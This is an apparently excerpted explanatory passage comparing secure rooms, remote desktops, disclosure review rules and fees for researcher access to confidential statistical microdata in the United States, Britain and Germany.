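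A Berlin economist who spends a semester at Berkeley therefore can't use the German terminal there, even when it is free. She can still send programs to Nuremberg by remote execution, which runs them on the more detailed data. A researcher based in America can do the same, or fly to a site in the EU.

German data centres are also opening their secure rooms to one another's users. *Remote Desktop Verarbeitung* (2025) describes a scheme in which each participating centre puts a thin client in its secure room, from which visitors can reach virtual desktops at the other centres. The centre that owns the data still decides who can see them. The scheme should reduce travel, although someone still has to maintain the terminals. *Access to confidential data* (Dummert, 2026) gives travel costs and the work of running access points as two reasons the FDZ has added remote desktops.

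### Britain's prefabricated rooms

In the UK, a university can install a small prefabricated secure room called a SafePod. It has a desk, two monitors, a door-control system and a security camera, and its computer hardware sits in a separate locked cupboard. According to ADR UK's *SafePod Network* page, researchers can use the pods to access data from six organisations, including the SRS, the Scottish Government and SAIL Databank. Each organisation decides whether and how its own researchers may use a pod.

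Because SafePods have a standard design, an agency can assess that design once instead of a different room at every university. The FSRDC program has to inspect each room individually because hosts fit the rooms into whatever buildings they have.

ADR UK says there are 24 SafePods in total. The SafePod Network's *Service status* page listed 22 in service on 26 March 2026, with another due to open at Aston University in May.

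Visitors must show an original passport or driving licence to a local coordinator, and may lose their booking if they arrive more than 15 minutes late without warning. The SafePod Network's *Booking Terms and Conditions* allow them to take in a purse or wallet, keys and identity documents, but phones and notebooks are not on the list. Written reminders of login details must stay in the locker outside. The terms also warn that the pods can get hot in summer and advise researchers to take breaks.

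The network has since developed a cheaper version called a SafePoint, a secure desk inside an approved room. ADR UK (2026) announced the first ones at the London School of Economics in January. The user wears a Bluetooth tag, and the monitors switch off when the tag moves away from the desk. This guards against the common mistake of stepping away and leaving data on the screen. At an FSRDC, the researcher has to remember to lock the terminal.

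### What the room cannot stop

Every secure room has to let approved researchers see the data, and they can remember what they see. An economist who remembers a company's sales figure can leave with that information even if a guard searches her bag.

How much this matters depends on what she wants to take. The FDZ's sample of work histories covers 2,060,628 people, according to *Das Forschungsdatenzentrum (FDZ) der Bundesagentur für Arbeit (BA)*, slides that Dummert (2026) presented in May. If a file had one row for each person, a researcher who memorised ten rows a visit and came 100 times a year would need about 2,000 years to copy it. Writing by hand would be faster, but at one row a minute for eight hours a day it would still take more than 4,000 days.

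A phone is a much bigger threat to a file of this size. If each photograph captured 40 rows and a researcher took one every five seconds, she could copy the whole file in about 72 hours. She would run a considerable risk of being caught on the security camera in that time, but she could photograph a few hundred rows in under a minute. This is a good reason to ban phones altogether, as the German and British rooms do. The American rule allows phones so that people can listen to music, which gives up a lot of protection.

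A secure room therefore makes it hard to take a whole dataset but does little to stop someone from taking a single fact, which is enough for a person who wants to know an ex-husband's income or a competitor's sales. Handwritten notes fall in between. The FSRDC rules forbid researchers to take them out, but a badge reader can't detect a folded page in a pocket, and there may be nobody at the door at 9 p.m.

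The room also does little to stop a researcher from using her approved files to look up someone she knows. She has a valid badge, is sitting at the right terminal, and is viewing her own project's records. The server logs may show that she searched for a 55-year-old vet in one rural county, which would be odd in a study of factory closures, but they only help if someone on staff reads that entry and asks her why.

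## Remote desktops outside the secure room

An FSRDC's thin client only displays a distant server's output, so a researcher could in principle see the same display at home. Several agencies now allow similar remote access. They keep the controls that run on the server, such as the activity log and the block on downloads, but lose most of those that depend on the building. In exchange, researchers don't have to travel to run a regression.

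### A morning's work at home

Suppose the Chicago economist has permission to work in her spare bedroom. She opens the Census Bureau's virtual desktop on her own computer and finds the same project files she uses in the secure room. She still can't reach the internet or download anything during the session, and the Bureau still logs what she does. To take out her table of earnings, she submits it for the same output review. The earnings records stay on the server in Maryland, so someone who steals her computer doesn't get them.

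| | In an FSRDC | In an approved home office |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sit | Bureau's server | Bureau's server |
| Internet during the session | None | None |
| Activity log and output review | Yes | Yes |
| Computer | Thin client with no hard drive | Researcher's own computer |
| Who could see the screen | People with a Bureau badge | Anyone in the house |
| Phones | Allowed, but not for calls, messages or the web | Banned |
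| Who is watching | Security cameras, and an administrator for part of the week | Nobody, apart from a video inspection at least once a year |

When a researcher works from home, the most obvious new risk is that someone else there will see her screen. In an FSRDC, anyone who walks up behind her has normally sworn the Census Bureau's oath, but at home it could be a spouse or a repair worker who has not.

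The rule on phones is stricter for a researcher working at home, who isn't allowed to have one in her office at all, but it is also much easier to break. If she photographs the screen in an FSRDC, the security camera may record her doing it. At home, she could avoid detection by putting the phone away before the annual inspection.

Sharing an account is also easier from home. In an FSRDC, a research assistant who borrowed a researcher's password would also need a badge and would appear on camera. At home, the researcher could log in and let the assistant take over, and the log would record everything under the researcher's name. The German data centres require a one-time code as well as a password. This protects against a stolen password, but a user could still read the code to someone else over the phone.

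A personal computer may be running software that records the screen or keystrokes, perhaps without its owner's knowledge. Vom Berge and colleagues describe two defences that Germany's federal and state statistical offices use and the FDZ does not. The first is a program on the user's computer that blocks screenshots, video streaming and keystroke recording. The remote desktop shows no applications unless this program is running. The second is a watermark that shows the user's account name and login time in five places on the screen, so staff can trace a photograph of the screen to an account. A careful thief could crop or blur the marks, so they probably deter casual sharing more than planned theft.

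France's CASD, a secure data centre for researchers who use confidential government records, supplies a locked terminal for researchers to use instead of their own computers. The terminal is more like an FSRDC thin client because the researcher can't install a screen recorder on it. She can still photograph the screen with a phone, and the centre has to provide and maintain the hardware.

### Who may work from home in the United States

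The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, requires researchers new to the FSRDC network to visit a center for their badge and orientation and to begin their first project there rather than at home. They must also belong to an institution that supports an FSRDC, or make another arrangement such as paying for a seat.

A researcher who wants to work remotely then chooses one workspace in her home that meets the Bureau's requirements. The permission covers only that room, so she can't use her campus office or her parents' house. Her administrator trains her and tests her on the rules. She signs a Remote Access Agreement confirming that the workspace qualifies and accepting the penalties for violations, and she must show the room to the administrator by video at least once a year. If she moves house, the Bureau suspends her remote access until it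 approves the new workspace.

Her project also has to qualify, which means every dataset in it must be eligible. If one of five files is ineligible, she has to do all the work in the secure room, including the work on the other four. A team that wants to work from home should therefore be careful about requesting additional datasets. The Bureau may also approve some members of a team and not others.

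Each partner agency decides whether to take part. This was the position in April 2025:

| Remote access through the FSRDC network | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Bureau of Economic Analysis; National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics; Census Bureau and the IRS Statistics of Income Division, for most data |
| Not allowed | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality; Bureau of Labor Statistics; Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; National Center for Health Statistics; Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration; Federal Reserve Board's Microeconomic Surveys Unit |

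An agency can refuse remote access in this setting and still run its own remote desktop. In July 2024, the American Economic Association mentioned the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Virtual Data Enclave as an existing way to reach confidential data. The National Center for Health Statistics has an enclave too. According to FedScoop's *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave*, which describes the plans before the enclave opened, the center would not require a background investigation. Outside researchers would show a driver's license to create an account, and staff would inspect their workplaces by video. The system blocked downloading, copying and pasting, printing and email. At that stage the center had approval for only ten virtual machines. Neil Russell, the head of its data center, said that number "seems ridiculous".

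Remote access does not speed up approval. Mary Campbell, a sociologist who directs an FSRDC in Texas, explained in America's DataHub's *Project Update Webinar* (2024) that researchers go through the same steps either way. They finish sooner only if they can work from home more often than they could visit the room. A project that needs 60 days of work would take five years for a researcher who can visit an FSRDC one day a month, but about 14 months if she can work from home one day a week.

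Many universities cannot quickly get a secure room of their own. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Access at Your Institution*, revised in December 2024, the network was not accepting applications for new centers and had set no date for doing so. A university can join a consortium that shares an existing center, but its researchers must travel there or accept what the Bureau calls the "limited terms" of remote access.

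### Can researchers use tax data at home?

The Census Bureau has published two different policies on which data researchers can use remotely. Under its April 2025 rules, they can use most of its data from home, including census data mixed with federal tax information, and a spreadsheet lists the exceptions. But according to its page on the application process, revised on 22 June 2026, remote access is available only to projects that use Title 13 data alone. That excludes any project with tax data, even if the tax data are mixed into a census file.

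It is unclear whether the Census Bureau still allows remote access to tax data. The stricter rule is on the later page, dated June 2026, so the Bureau may have withdrawn this access by then. But it may instead have updated only part of that page and left an old answer online. The page also bans phones from FSRDCs, although the Bureau's handbook of February 2026 allows them, and it still refers to remote access as a set of "pilot programs". The handbook refers researchers to the separate remote-access page for details. Neither that page nor the June page mentions a change of policy.

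A plausible reason for the stricter policy is that the IRS's two-barrier rule is hard to meet in a house. The researcher's family is already past the front door, so the only barrier left is the door of the room where the researcher works.

The answer matters to economists who study firms, including the Chicago economist, whose project depends on tax data. The April 2025 rules would let her apply to work from home after starting in the secure room, unless any of her datasets is on the list of exceptions. The June 2026 rule would require her to do the whole project in the secure room. She should ask her administrator before taking a job two hours away.

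### Britain's two permissions

To work outside a secure room in the UK, a researcher needs permission for both her project and her employer. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* sorts projects into three levels. Researchers can work on a level 1 project only in a secure room, which may be run by ONS or be a SafePod or SafePoint. Level 2 also allows work from their organisation's office, and level 3 adds work from home. The owner of each dataset sets its conditions, and the project takes the lowest level of any dataset in it.

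The employer's permission comes from an agreement with ONS called Assured Organisational Connectivity. To get one, the organisation must meet ONS's standards for physical security, governance and technology. The agreement may cover office access only, or home access as well. The researcher gets the lower of her employer's permission and her project's. For example, if her project is at level 3 but her university has only office access, she has to work from the office. If her university has full approval but one of her datasets is at level 1, she has to book a secure room. ONS's own rooms, in Hampshire and South Wales, are open from nine to four on weekdays.

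Researchers who connect to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) from home must use their employer's computer and its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that routes their traffic through the employer's systems. They may connect only from the home address they have registered with ONS, and never from abroad. They may use their phones only to receive login codes. The US Census Bureau bans phones from the home office but lets researchers use their own computers.

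Universities have turned these conditions into their own rules. At St George's, University of London, the *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) requires the research office to keep a register of who may connect and makes the deputy principal for research responsible for the contract with ONS. The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* allows connections on campus only from a secure room that ONS has approved, so a researcher with home access may be able to work there but not in her campus office.

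Some of these rules depend on users to follow them. ONS told SRS users that a small number of researchers had in the past connected over their home WiFi without going through their organisation, some perhaps by accident. Organisations have continued to sign connection agreements, and ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* reports that the number of agreements rose by 20 in a single year.

### Germany's office-only access

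Germany lets researchers use a remote desktop at the office but not at home, the reverse of the United States. The FDZ and the statistical offices both require researchers to work on their institution's premises, on a computer that the institution supervises. The FDZ accepts only institutions in Germany, while the statistical offices accept those anywhere in the European Union.

The contrast probably reflects whom each agency has chosen to trust. The Census Bureau has investigated the researcher herself, so it can trust her to some extent when she works at home. The German centres have a contract with her university, which controls its own offices but has little say over her flat. Under the FDZ-IAB's *Legal bases*, only the people named in the agreement may use the data, and only in the rooms it names.

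The university must also commit to a security plan for those rooms. To avoid long negotiations, the German centres wrote the plan themselves as a list of minimum requirements. The university must have a current firewall, virus protection and an up-to-date operating system, and must control who enters the building or office. If a colleague outside the project might see the screen, the researcher must lock it or minimise the window. Vom Berge and colleagues suggest privacy film, partitions or single offices as further protection.

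German law treats showing a record on a screen as transmitting it, so both centres also have to make the data themselves safer, and they have chosen different methods.

The statistical offices remove detail from the files they offer remotely, and researchers can publish results from these files once staff have checked the results. The remote version of the hospital statistics has 47 of the original 78 variables. It gives each hospital a made-up code, shows its location only by state and caps patients' ages at 90. The remote version of the microcensus, a yearly survey of 1% of German households, gives more precise locations, dividing the country into about 150 areas, compared with the 16 states in the file that researchers can download. The offices have not made remote versions of their business statistics, because they would have to remove so much that few researchers would want what was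 left.

The FDZ's remote desktop provides detailed variables, but some of the values are deliberately false. The FDZ randomly swaps districts among people in the same state, so a worker who lives in a small Bavarian district may appear in a different Bavarian district. It scrambles detailed occupations, industries and nationalities in a similar way, always within a broader group, and assigns birth months at random. When it scrambles establishments, it takes their size into account, so that a large plant is less likely to end up in an industry made up of tiny workshops. Researchers get these detailed variables only if they can justify the request. Otherwise they see accurate but broader categories, such as the state.

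Suppose, for example, that a state has two districts with 100 laid-off workers in each. Workers in the first district lost 30% of their earnings on average, and those in the second lost 10%. After random swapping, each district has a mixture of both groups, so the remote desktop shows a loss of about 20% in each. The state average is still correct at 20%, but the difference between the districts has disappeared.

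The researcher writes and tests her program on the remote desktop, then submits it for remote execution through JoSuA, which runs it on the data with the true districts. The files and variables have the same names in both versions, so she doesn't have to change the program. After the output review, she receives the real figures of 30% and 10%. The FDZ releases results only through JoSuA, partly so that nobody publishes the scrambled figures by mistake. She therefore has to use Stata, the only statistical software that JoSuA runs.

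Scrambling makes it harder to identify people from the records on the FDZ's screen, a danger that the other controls handle badly. A photograph of the screen would show partly false records, and a user who looks for a neighbour by district, occupation and nationality will probably find other people. But the wages are still real, and someone who knew enough about the neighbour's career might recognise her from the dates of her jobs.

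The FDZ can use this method for almost all of its administrative records. The FDZ-IAB's *New data access mode* announced the service with two data products, and the service had four by June 2026. Surveys are harder to add because their questions change and staff would have to revise the protection after every new round.

### Is the room still worth having?

Researchers want remote access. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (Castro, 2024) reports preliminary results from a survey of prospective FSRDC users. On a five-point scale of usefulness, academics rated online access 4.9 and in-person access 3.3, while people outside universities rated them 4.6 and 2.7. These ratings show what researchers would find convenient but don't measure whether the data would be safe.

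People who think remote access is about as safe as the secure room can point out that the server provides most of the protection. In both settings, researchers can't download the file, and staff check every result. The room may also be less closely watched than it sounds, since an FSRDC researcher can work there alone at night with her phone.

They can also point to other countries. According to vom Berge and colleagues, researchers commonly reach official microdata by remote desktop in Finland, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and France, and Austria is a recent addition. Denmark was already using thin clients when ONS began its pilot in 2004. This is reasonable evidence that an agency can run such a service without a scandal forcing it to close, though it doesn't show how often someone has photographed a screen.

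The best argument for secure rooms is that no agency can see what a remote researcher does in front of the screen. Russell conceded that the health statistics center could not prevent a researcher from photographing output before review, though he said such people could be caught. He had seen journal articles based on restricted data whose results the center could not account for. But he said this before the virtual enclave opened, so those results must have escaped under the older arrangements and, if anything, show that secure rooms leak too.

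The protection a secure room adds depends on what someone is trying to take. Photographing the FDZ's whole sample of work histories would take roughly 70 hours. In a secure room, a researcher would have to do this in front of a camera or a supervisor, but at home she could do it unseen for an hour every evening over ten weeks. An agency that checks its server logs could catch her in either place, because the logs would show her paging through hundreds of records a minute, which no honest analysis requires.

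The theft of a single record is hard to detect in the log, because opening one row looks like ordinary work. A supervised room where phones are banned protects against this much better than a home office does, and an FSRDC at night is somewhere in between. Secure rooms are therefore most valuable for data in which one row is worth stealing, such as a large company's sales. For a coarsened household survey, the extra protection probably doesn't justify the travel.

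Secure rooms also let researchers in Germany see more detailed data than a remote desktop does, so closing the rooms would end some projects or push them into remote execution. Researchers also learn from the people they meet in the rooms. At the America's DataHub webinar, the Census Bureau's Mike Castro said that users had told of virtual access making them more productive. He added that they might lose some of this contact.

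Agencies are more likely to notice a breach in a secure room than in a researcher's home, so a count of known breaches cannot show by itself which is safer. Suppose researchers take ten forbidden photographs in secure rooms and ten at home over the same number of working hours. If cameras and supervisors catch five in the rooms and the agency learns of only one at home, homes will look five times safer in the records. To compare them fairly, an agency would need a test that works equally well in both places, such as planting distinctive false records in the data and watching for them to appear elsewhere.

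## Moving code, data and results across the boundary

The Chicago economist can't copy files into or out of her project space, whether she works in the secure room or at home, so Census Bureau staff have to move them for her. Bringing in a program or an outside dataset mostly involves paperwork, but taking results out requires a detailed review.

### Getting code and data in

Code is the simplest thing to move. If a researcher has already written code on her own laptop, the Census Bureau lets her email it to her administrator with an upload form, as long as it contains no data.

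Suppose a researcher also wants to use county unemployment rates and a commercial database of plant closures. The unemployment rates may already be in a folder of public datasets on the Bureau's server, in which case she can use them. Otherwise, the lead researcher signs a form for each dataset and the administrator arranges the upload. The closure database is proprietary, so she also needs a signed agreement with its owner and, if she bought it, proof of purchase. She sends the database through a secure link because the Bureau accepts only small, non-confidential files by email.

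If a researcher finds a useful dataset halfway through a project, the Bureau must approve it before staff will upload it, even if it is public. She must explain how she will use it, whether she will link it to other records, which of the project's promised benefits it supports and where it fits in her timeline. The Bureau probably requires this for confidentiality as well as legal reasons. For example, a list of closed plants with names and closing dates could be used to identify an anonymous plant in the Bureau's files.

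### Linking records about people

Suppose a state agency gives a researcher a list of 8,000 people who attended retraining courses, and she wants to know what they earned afterwards. The earnings files contain no names, so she can't match them to the list herself. The Bureau does the matching for a fee.

According to the Census Bureau's *Data Ingest and Linkage* page, staff first check that the file contains only what the agreement with its owner allows. A linkage team then compares each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number with reference files. These files come from Social Security records and from addresses in other federal files, according to the Bureau's *Record Linkage and the Person Identification Validation System (PVS)*. When the team finds a match, it replaces the person's identifying details with a Protected Identification Key, a made-up code that also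 identifies the person in the earnings files.

The matching is probabilistic, meaning the software estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person. Elizabeth Marsh and Liz Marsh, with the same birth date and address, would probably get the same key. Someone with no Social Security number on the list and an old address might not get a key.

Missing keys can bias the results. If staff assign keys to 7,200 of the 8,000 trainees, the other 800 drop out of the earnings analysis. If many of those 800 moved after losing their jobs, the study would mostly describe people who did not move. The U.S. Census Bureau tells researchers to check their data for missing identifiers before they apply.

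### How a table gets out

The economist now has her table of forty numbers on earnings before and after a closure. Under the FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), she puts it in a dated folder with a request memo, the programs that produced it and supporting counts of how many different people or firms are in each sample. The memo describes the output and the sample behind each figure. She also runs a program that highlights any number she has not rounded.

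The lead researcher has to agree to the request. The administrator then checks the files and may ask for changes before sending them to a disclosure avoidance officer at Census headquarters. The officer can approve most requests alone, and the Bureau emails the cleared file to the researcher, usually some weeks after she submitted it. The email includes an approval number, which she must print in her paper with a disclaimer that the views are her own. The American Statistical Association notes that if she used another organisation's data, the supplier may also want to check that the finished paper matches the original proposal.

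Riskier requests go to the Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules and meets on Mondays. A request is typically riskier because it involves small cells, unusual methods, small areas or many estimates. The researcher writes a summary that someone outside her field can understand, explaining why she needs the output in that form. The board may suggest a safer way to make the same point.

The number of estimates matters because someone with enough published figures from one sample could work backwards to the records, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) sets two limits on what an officer can approve without the board: at most 5,000 estimates from the same sample, and at least 30 people or firms in the sample for each estimate. The economist's forty numbers therefore need a sample of at least 1,200 workers. The limits are cumulative,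 so she can't avoid them by splitting her table into several requests.

If she only needs to tell a conference that closures reduce earnings, she can ask to release just the sign of an estimate and whether it is statistically significant. This is faster and normally doesn't count towards the limits. She could say that the effect is "negative and significant" but not that it is "large", since that indicates its size.

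### What reviewers look for in the counts

Every cell in a released table must include at least three people or firms, and some need more. For business figures based on tax data, the minimum is 3 firms for a national estimate, 10 for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a zip code. Researchers also can't release a true median, because it is usually one person's actual value, but they can report the average of the middle 11 values.

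Reviewers also check what a reader could learn by subtracting one result from another. Suppose the economist releases average earnings for workers at 60 closed plants. She then discovers that one plant had only changed owners, not closed, and asks to release the average for the other 59. Anyone with both averages and the exact number of workers in each group could calculate average earnings at the plant she dropped. Rounding makes this harder, but the difference still describes a single firm and so fails the minimum count. She may therefore be unable to publish the corrected figure. Researchers are much better off finishing their data cleaning before they request any release.

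Counts alone don't protect large firms, so for business data from 1992 onwards the Bureau also applies the p-percent rule, which is meant to stop one firm in a cell from estimating a rival's figure too closely. The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a cell shows total sales of 100. The largest firm contributes 70, the second largest 25, and fifty small firms share the remaining 5. The second firm can subtract its own 25 from the total and estimate the largest firm's sales at 75, which is about 7% too high. If p is 10, the estimate must be off by at least 10% for the cell to pass, so this cell fails even though it contains 52 firms.

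In general, if *X* is the cell total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the cell passes when

$$X - x_1 - x_2 \geq \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

The left side is the small firms' total sales, which is also the error in the second firm's estimate. Here it is 5, which is less than 7 (10% of 70), so the cell fails. If the small firms had sold 10 instead, the total would be 105, the second firm's estimate would be 80, and the cell would pass.

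The second example also suggests why agencies keep p secret. A rival who knew that the cell had passed with p at 10 would know that the small firms sold at least a tenth as much as the largest firm. The largest firm could then have sold at most 80 ÷ 1.1, or about 72.7, which is much closer to the true figure of 70.

The economist's tables describe workers, so reviewers apply the same test to the number of workers each firm contributes to the sample. In the handbook's example, 950 of 1,000 workers work for one firm, and the other 50 each work for a different firm. A table of the workers' average pay would mostly reveal what the one large employer pays.

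### Regressions and small areas

Regression coefficients usually pass disclosure review more easily than tables. A firm can subtract its own sales from a total but not from a coefficient, which depends on how several variables vary together across the whole sample. For most linear regressions on firms, reviewers therefore don't need to run the p-percent test on sales, payroll and every other amount in the model. They check the number of firms and whether one or two of them supply most of the observations. If each firm appears only once, the regression automatically passes the second check.

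Some regressions reveal the same information as a table of averages. Suppose a researcher regresses sales on a single yes-or-no variable for whether a firm later closed, and reports a constant of 50 and a coefficient of −10. Average sales were then 50 for firms that survived and 40 for firms that closed. The lighter check is available only if the researcher leaves at least one coefficient out of the reported results or includes a continuous variable, such as the firm's age, in the regression.

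Tables for small areas are riskier to release because each cell has fewer people, and outsiders can more easily match those people to other sources. The Bureau applies extra rules to any area, or group of areas, that covers only part of a state and has fewer people than the least populous state. Only about 4% of counties are big enough to avoid these rules on their own, so a researcher making a national map of county earnings could fill in roughly 100 counties.

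Estimates for smaller areas go to the board and will probably need added noise (random changes to the figures). This requirement is now awkward because the Department of Commerce has banned noise in the statistics that the Census Bureau publishes (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The Bureau must instead publish less detail or, as a last resort, withhold figures.

Outside researchers are exempt from the Census Bureau's new limits on disclosure avoidance methods. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that they can still use other methods in reports from a Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC), with the usual disclaimer. An economist could therefore publish a noisy county estimate that the Bureau could not publish itself. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that in August the Bureau was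 still reviewing projects that outside researchers conduct jointly with its staff.

### Safe results that stay inside

The Bureau can withhold a result that passes every confidentiality check if it falls outside the project's approved scope. Suppose the economist, whose proposal was about earnings, notices that many laid-off workers start their own businesses. The Bureau would withhold her table showing this, even though it covers 50,000 people and reveals nothing about any of them.

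Special Sworn Status lets a researcher carry out one approved project, and she may use tax data only for purposes that tax law authorises. An unapproved use of the records is unlawful even if the resulting table is harmless. Restricting her to the approved project also gives the proposal review some force, since she could otherwise win approval for a study of the business register and then do whatever she liked.

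The scope rule has a drawback, because researchers often find their best question after they have seen the data. The rule doesn't hide anyone's identity, so the Bureau could widen projects more readily without weakening confidentiality. It would have to spend more time on reviews, and for tax data it would need the IRS to agree.

### Taking programs out

Journals increasingly want the code behind a paper. Staff review programs more quickly than results, but only if the code contains no information from the confidential data. Keeping that information out is hard because researchers write what they learn about the data into their code. A line that drops incomes over $100,000 is usually fine, but a cutoff of $104,326 isn't, since it probably came from someone's record. Naming a county can reveal that a survey sampled people there, which is also confidential. Even a comment such as "only a few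 observations were dropped here" can reveal something about the data.

Readers who get the code still can't run it on the data, so they have to trust that it produced the published table. TRACE's *Federal Research Data Centers* proposes a way to certify that it did. The Census servers would run the final program from start to finish with nobody able to intervene, then digitally sign a record of the data, code and output. The confidentiality review would follow as usual.

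### Software and AI assistants

The Census Bureau provides the common statistics packages, along with DuckDB for querying large files, GRASS GIS for maps and Mathematica. Researchers can also reuse cleared code from a shared library, so they don't have to repeat someone else's data cleaning. A chat program inside the environment lets teammates at different centers discuss uncleared results, which they can't do over the phone.

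The Bureau's software list, last revised in September 2025, includes no AI coding assistant. Researchers also have no internet connection, so they can't use an assistant that runs on an outside company's servers. The same is true at the UK's Secure Research Service and the German guest workplaces.

An agency could provide an AI assistant inside the secure environment by installing a model on its own servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The assistant could then read error messages and even records without any data leaving the environment, and staff would still review the results.

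Taking out a model trained on the records would be much harder. The model might have memorised some records, and if reviewers counted each weight as an estimate, even a small model would exceed the limit of 5,000 estimates many times over.

For now, the economist can use an assistant on her own computer to write a program, test it on public or invented data, and then upload it. She still can't describe an uncleared result to the assistant or type in a record she remembers. German researchers have an advantage because the IAB publishes test data for all the FDZ's data products. An assistant can work with those files directly, and the researcher can then send the finished program to Nuremberg to run on the real data.

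## What access costs and who pays

In the FSRDC network, federal agencies, host institutions and researchers share the cost of the secure room, the administrator who guides the Chicago economist and the staff who check her tables. The agencies collect the data and run the servers, then recover some of their costs from hosts and researchers. The host pays for the room and recovers part of that from other universities and individual projects. Three years of access could cost the economist nothing or as much as $60,000, depending mostly on which university employs her.

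### What the host pays

In 1998, when the network had only two pilot sites, the Census Bureau announced that new centers would have to finance themselves. It estimated running costs at $250,000 a year, including space, equipment, an on-site employee and support from headquarters. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then.

The Census Bureau's 2017 guidelines give a more detailed estimate of what a host pays the Bureau in its first five years. The largest expense is the administrator, who can be a full-time employee or a doctoral student working half-time.

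| Payment to the Bureau (2017 estimate) | Year 1 | Year 4 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $50,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Output review | $6,000 | $24,000 | $84,000 |
| Administrator: half-time student | $35,421 | $52,421 | $221,937 |
| Administrator: full-time employee | $125,663 | $138,231 | $666,020 |
| **Total with student** | $91,421 | $76,421 | $455,937 |
| **Total with full-time employee** | $181,663 | $162,231 | $900,020 |

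The Bureau's fee pages from 2025 and 2026 describe similar costs without giving amounts. Federal salaries have risen since 2017, so hosts probably pay more now.

The infrastructure charge, which presumably pays for the router and thin clients, ends after three years. The output review charge rises at first, probably because a new center starts with few projects and few results to check. The guidelines also mention a network service fee, but the estimate has no line with that name, so the review charge may be the same fee.

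With overheads, a full-time administrator with a starting salary of $72,168 costs the host $125,663 in the first year. A student looks much cheaper, but the Bureau may then charge more for output review, and the university is expected to provide tuition and health insurance. Tuition and insurance together came to about $22,750 a year at Cornell in 2013.

The totals exclude the cost of the room. According to the guidelines, preparing a site can cost from "a few hundred dollars to many thousands". A few hundred dollars would probably be enough only for a room that already had full-height walls and a solid door. The host also pays for the alarm system, rent, utilities and an executive director, who is typically a professor who gets time off from other duties instead of extra pay.

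A university can instead open a branch of an existing center, but the 2017 estimate for a branch is only $32,000 lower over five years, partly because the branch pays a $100,000 fee in its first year. The branch must also replace its own equipment every five years for roughly $50,000, which is more than the saving. A branch within 50 miles of the main center may be able to share that center's administrator, which would save much more.

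The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, has helped new centers start. NSF's *Restricted-Access Research Data Centers (RDCs)* (2015) allowed a host to request up to $100,000 a year for one to three years. The grant could pay for rent, the executive director's salary and services from the Bureau, but not for the administrator. According to the Bureau's guidelines, NSF cannot give its money to another federal agency because that would override Congress's power to set agency budgets. A host with the maximum grant and a full-time administrator would therefore still need about $390,000 from other sources to pay for the administrator over the first three years.

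### How the Bureau's costs reach researchers

According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, the Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its data. Its financial agreement is with the host, which reimburses the Bureau for the administrator, output review and some related costs, and may pass them on through its own access fees. The law behind these partnerships, section 1525 of Title 15, covers joint projects in which the Bureau and a nonprofit partner divide the costs fairly.

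Under the 2017 estimate, a host with a full-time administrator would pay the Census Bureau an average of $180,000 a year. It could cover this with nine outside projects paying $20,000 each, or twelve paying $15,000. Researchers on these projects pay a university, but much of the money goes to the Bureau.

Payments for record linkage also go through the host. The U.S. Census Bureau must recover the full cost of this work, and in fiscal year 2024 it told researchers to expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset.

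The program's management office charges the other agencies in the network for each project, and some of them pass the cost on to the researcher. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges researchers, but its fees often do not cover the full cost of the service.

### The researcher's price list

The largest charge for most outside researchers is the host's site fee. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* puts the customary fee across the network at $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year. Penn's own researchers currently pay no site fee.

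Charges for data vary by agency. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its expected fees. First-year fees are higher because they include contracting costs and background checks.

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Site fee, member institution | Usually nothing |
| Site fee, non-member | Customarily $15,000–$20,000 per project per year |
| Census Bureau data | Nothing directly |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics data | Nothing for the data |
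| BEA data, fiscal year 2027 | $7,744 for a project's first year, or $2,032 for a later year |
| NCHS data | At least $3,000 per project |
| Special Sworn Status application through NCHS | $1,800 for a researcher without active status |
| Record linkage, fiscal year 2024 | At least $25,000 per dataset |

A team of three new researchers using NCHS data would pay at least $8,400, because the application fees are added to the project fee. Requesting more years of data can also cost more. NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing* counts each year separately, so the 2006–2010 National Survey of Family Growth counts as five years of data even though it was a single survey round.

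The Chicago economist uses the Census Bureau's own data, so she could do her basic study at a member university without paying a fee. Linking the list of 8,000 people who took retraining courses to that data would cost at least $25,000, or about $3 a name. Lists from three states would cost at least $75,000, since the minimum applies to each dataset. She would have to raise the money fairly quickly, because the Bureau's estimate is valid for only a year.

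Researchers who work from home may still have to pay the site fee. The Bureau says hosts incur significant costs for both remote access and the secure room, and must collect fees to provide them.

### A three-year project, inside and outside the consortium

Suppose a colleague of the economist wants to know whether foreign-owned companies close their American factories sooner than domestic ones. She plans to use BEA's data on multinational companies for three years, starting in fiscal year 2027. BEA has not listed fees beyond that year, but its charge for continuing projects has risen by about 2% a year, so the calculation applies the same increase to later years.

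| | Member university | Non-member university |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, first year | $7,744 | $7,744 |
| BEA, second year | about $2,073 | about $2,073 |
| BEA, third year | about $2,114 | about $2,114 |
| Site fee, three years | $0 | $45,000–$60,000 |
| **Total** | **about $11,900** | **about $56,900–$71,900** |

The outside researcher pays roughly five to six times as much as an insider for the same data. The site fee makes up about four-fifths of her bill. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's fee and the usual site fee are both charged per project, so she can split them with her co-authors.

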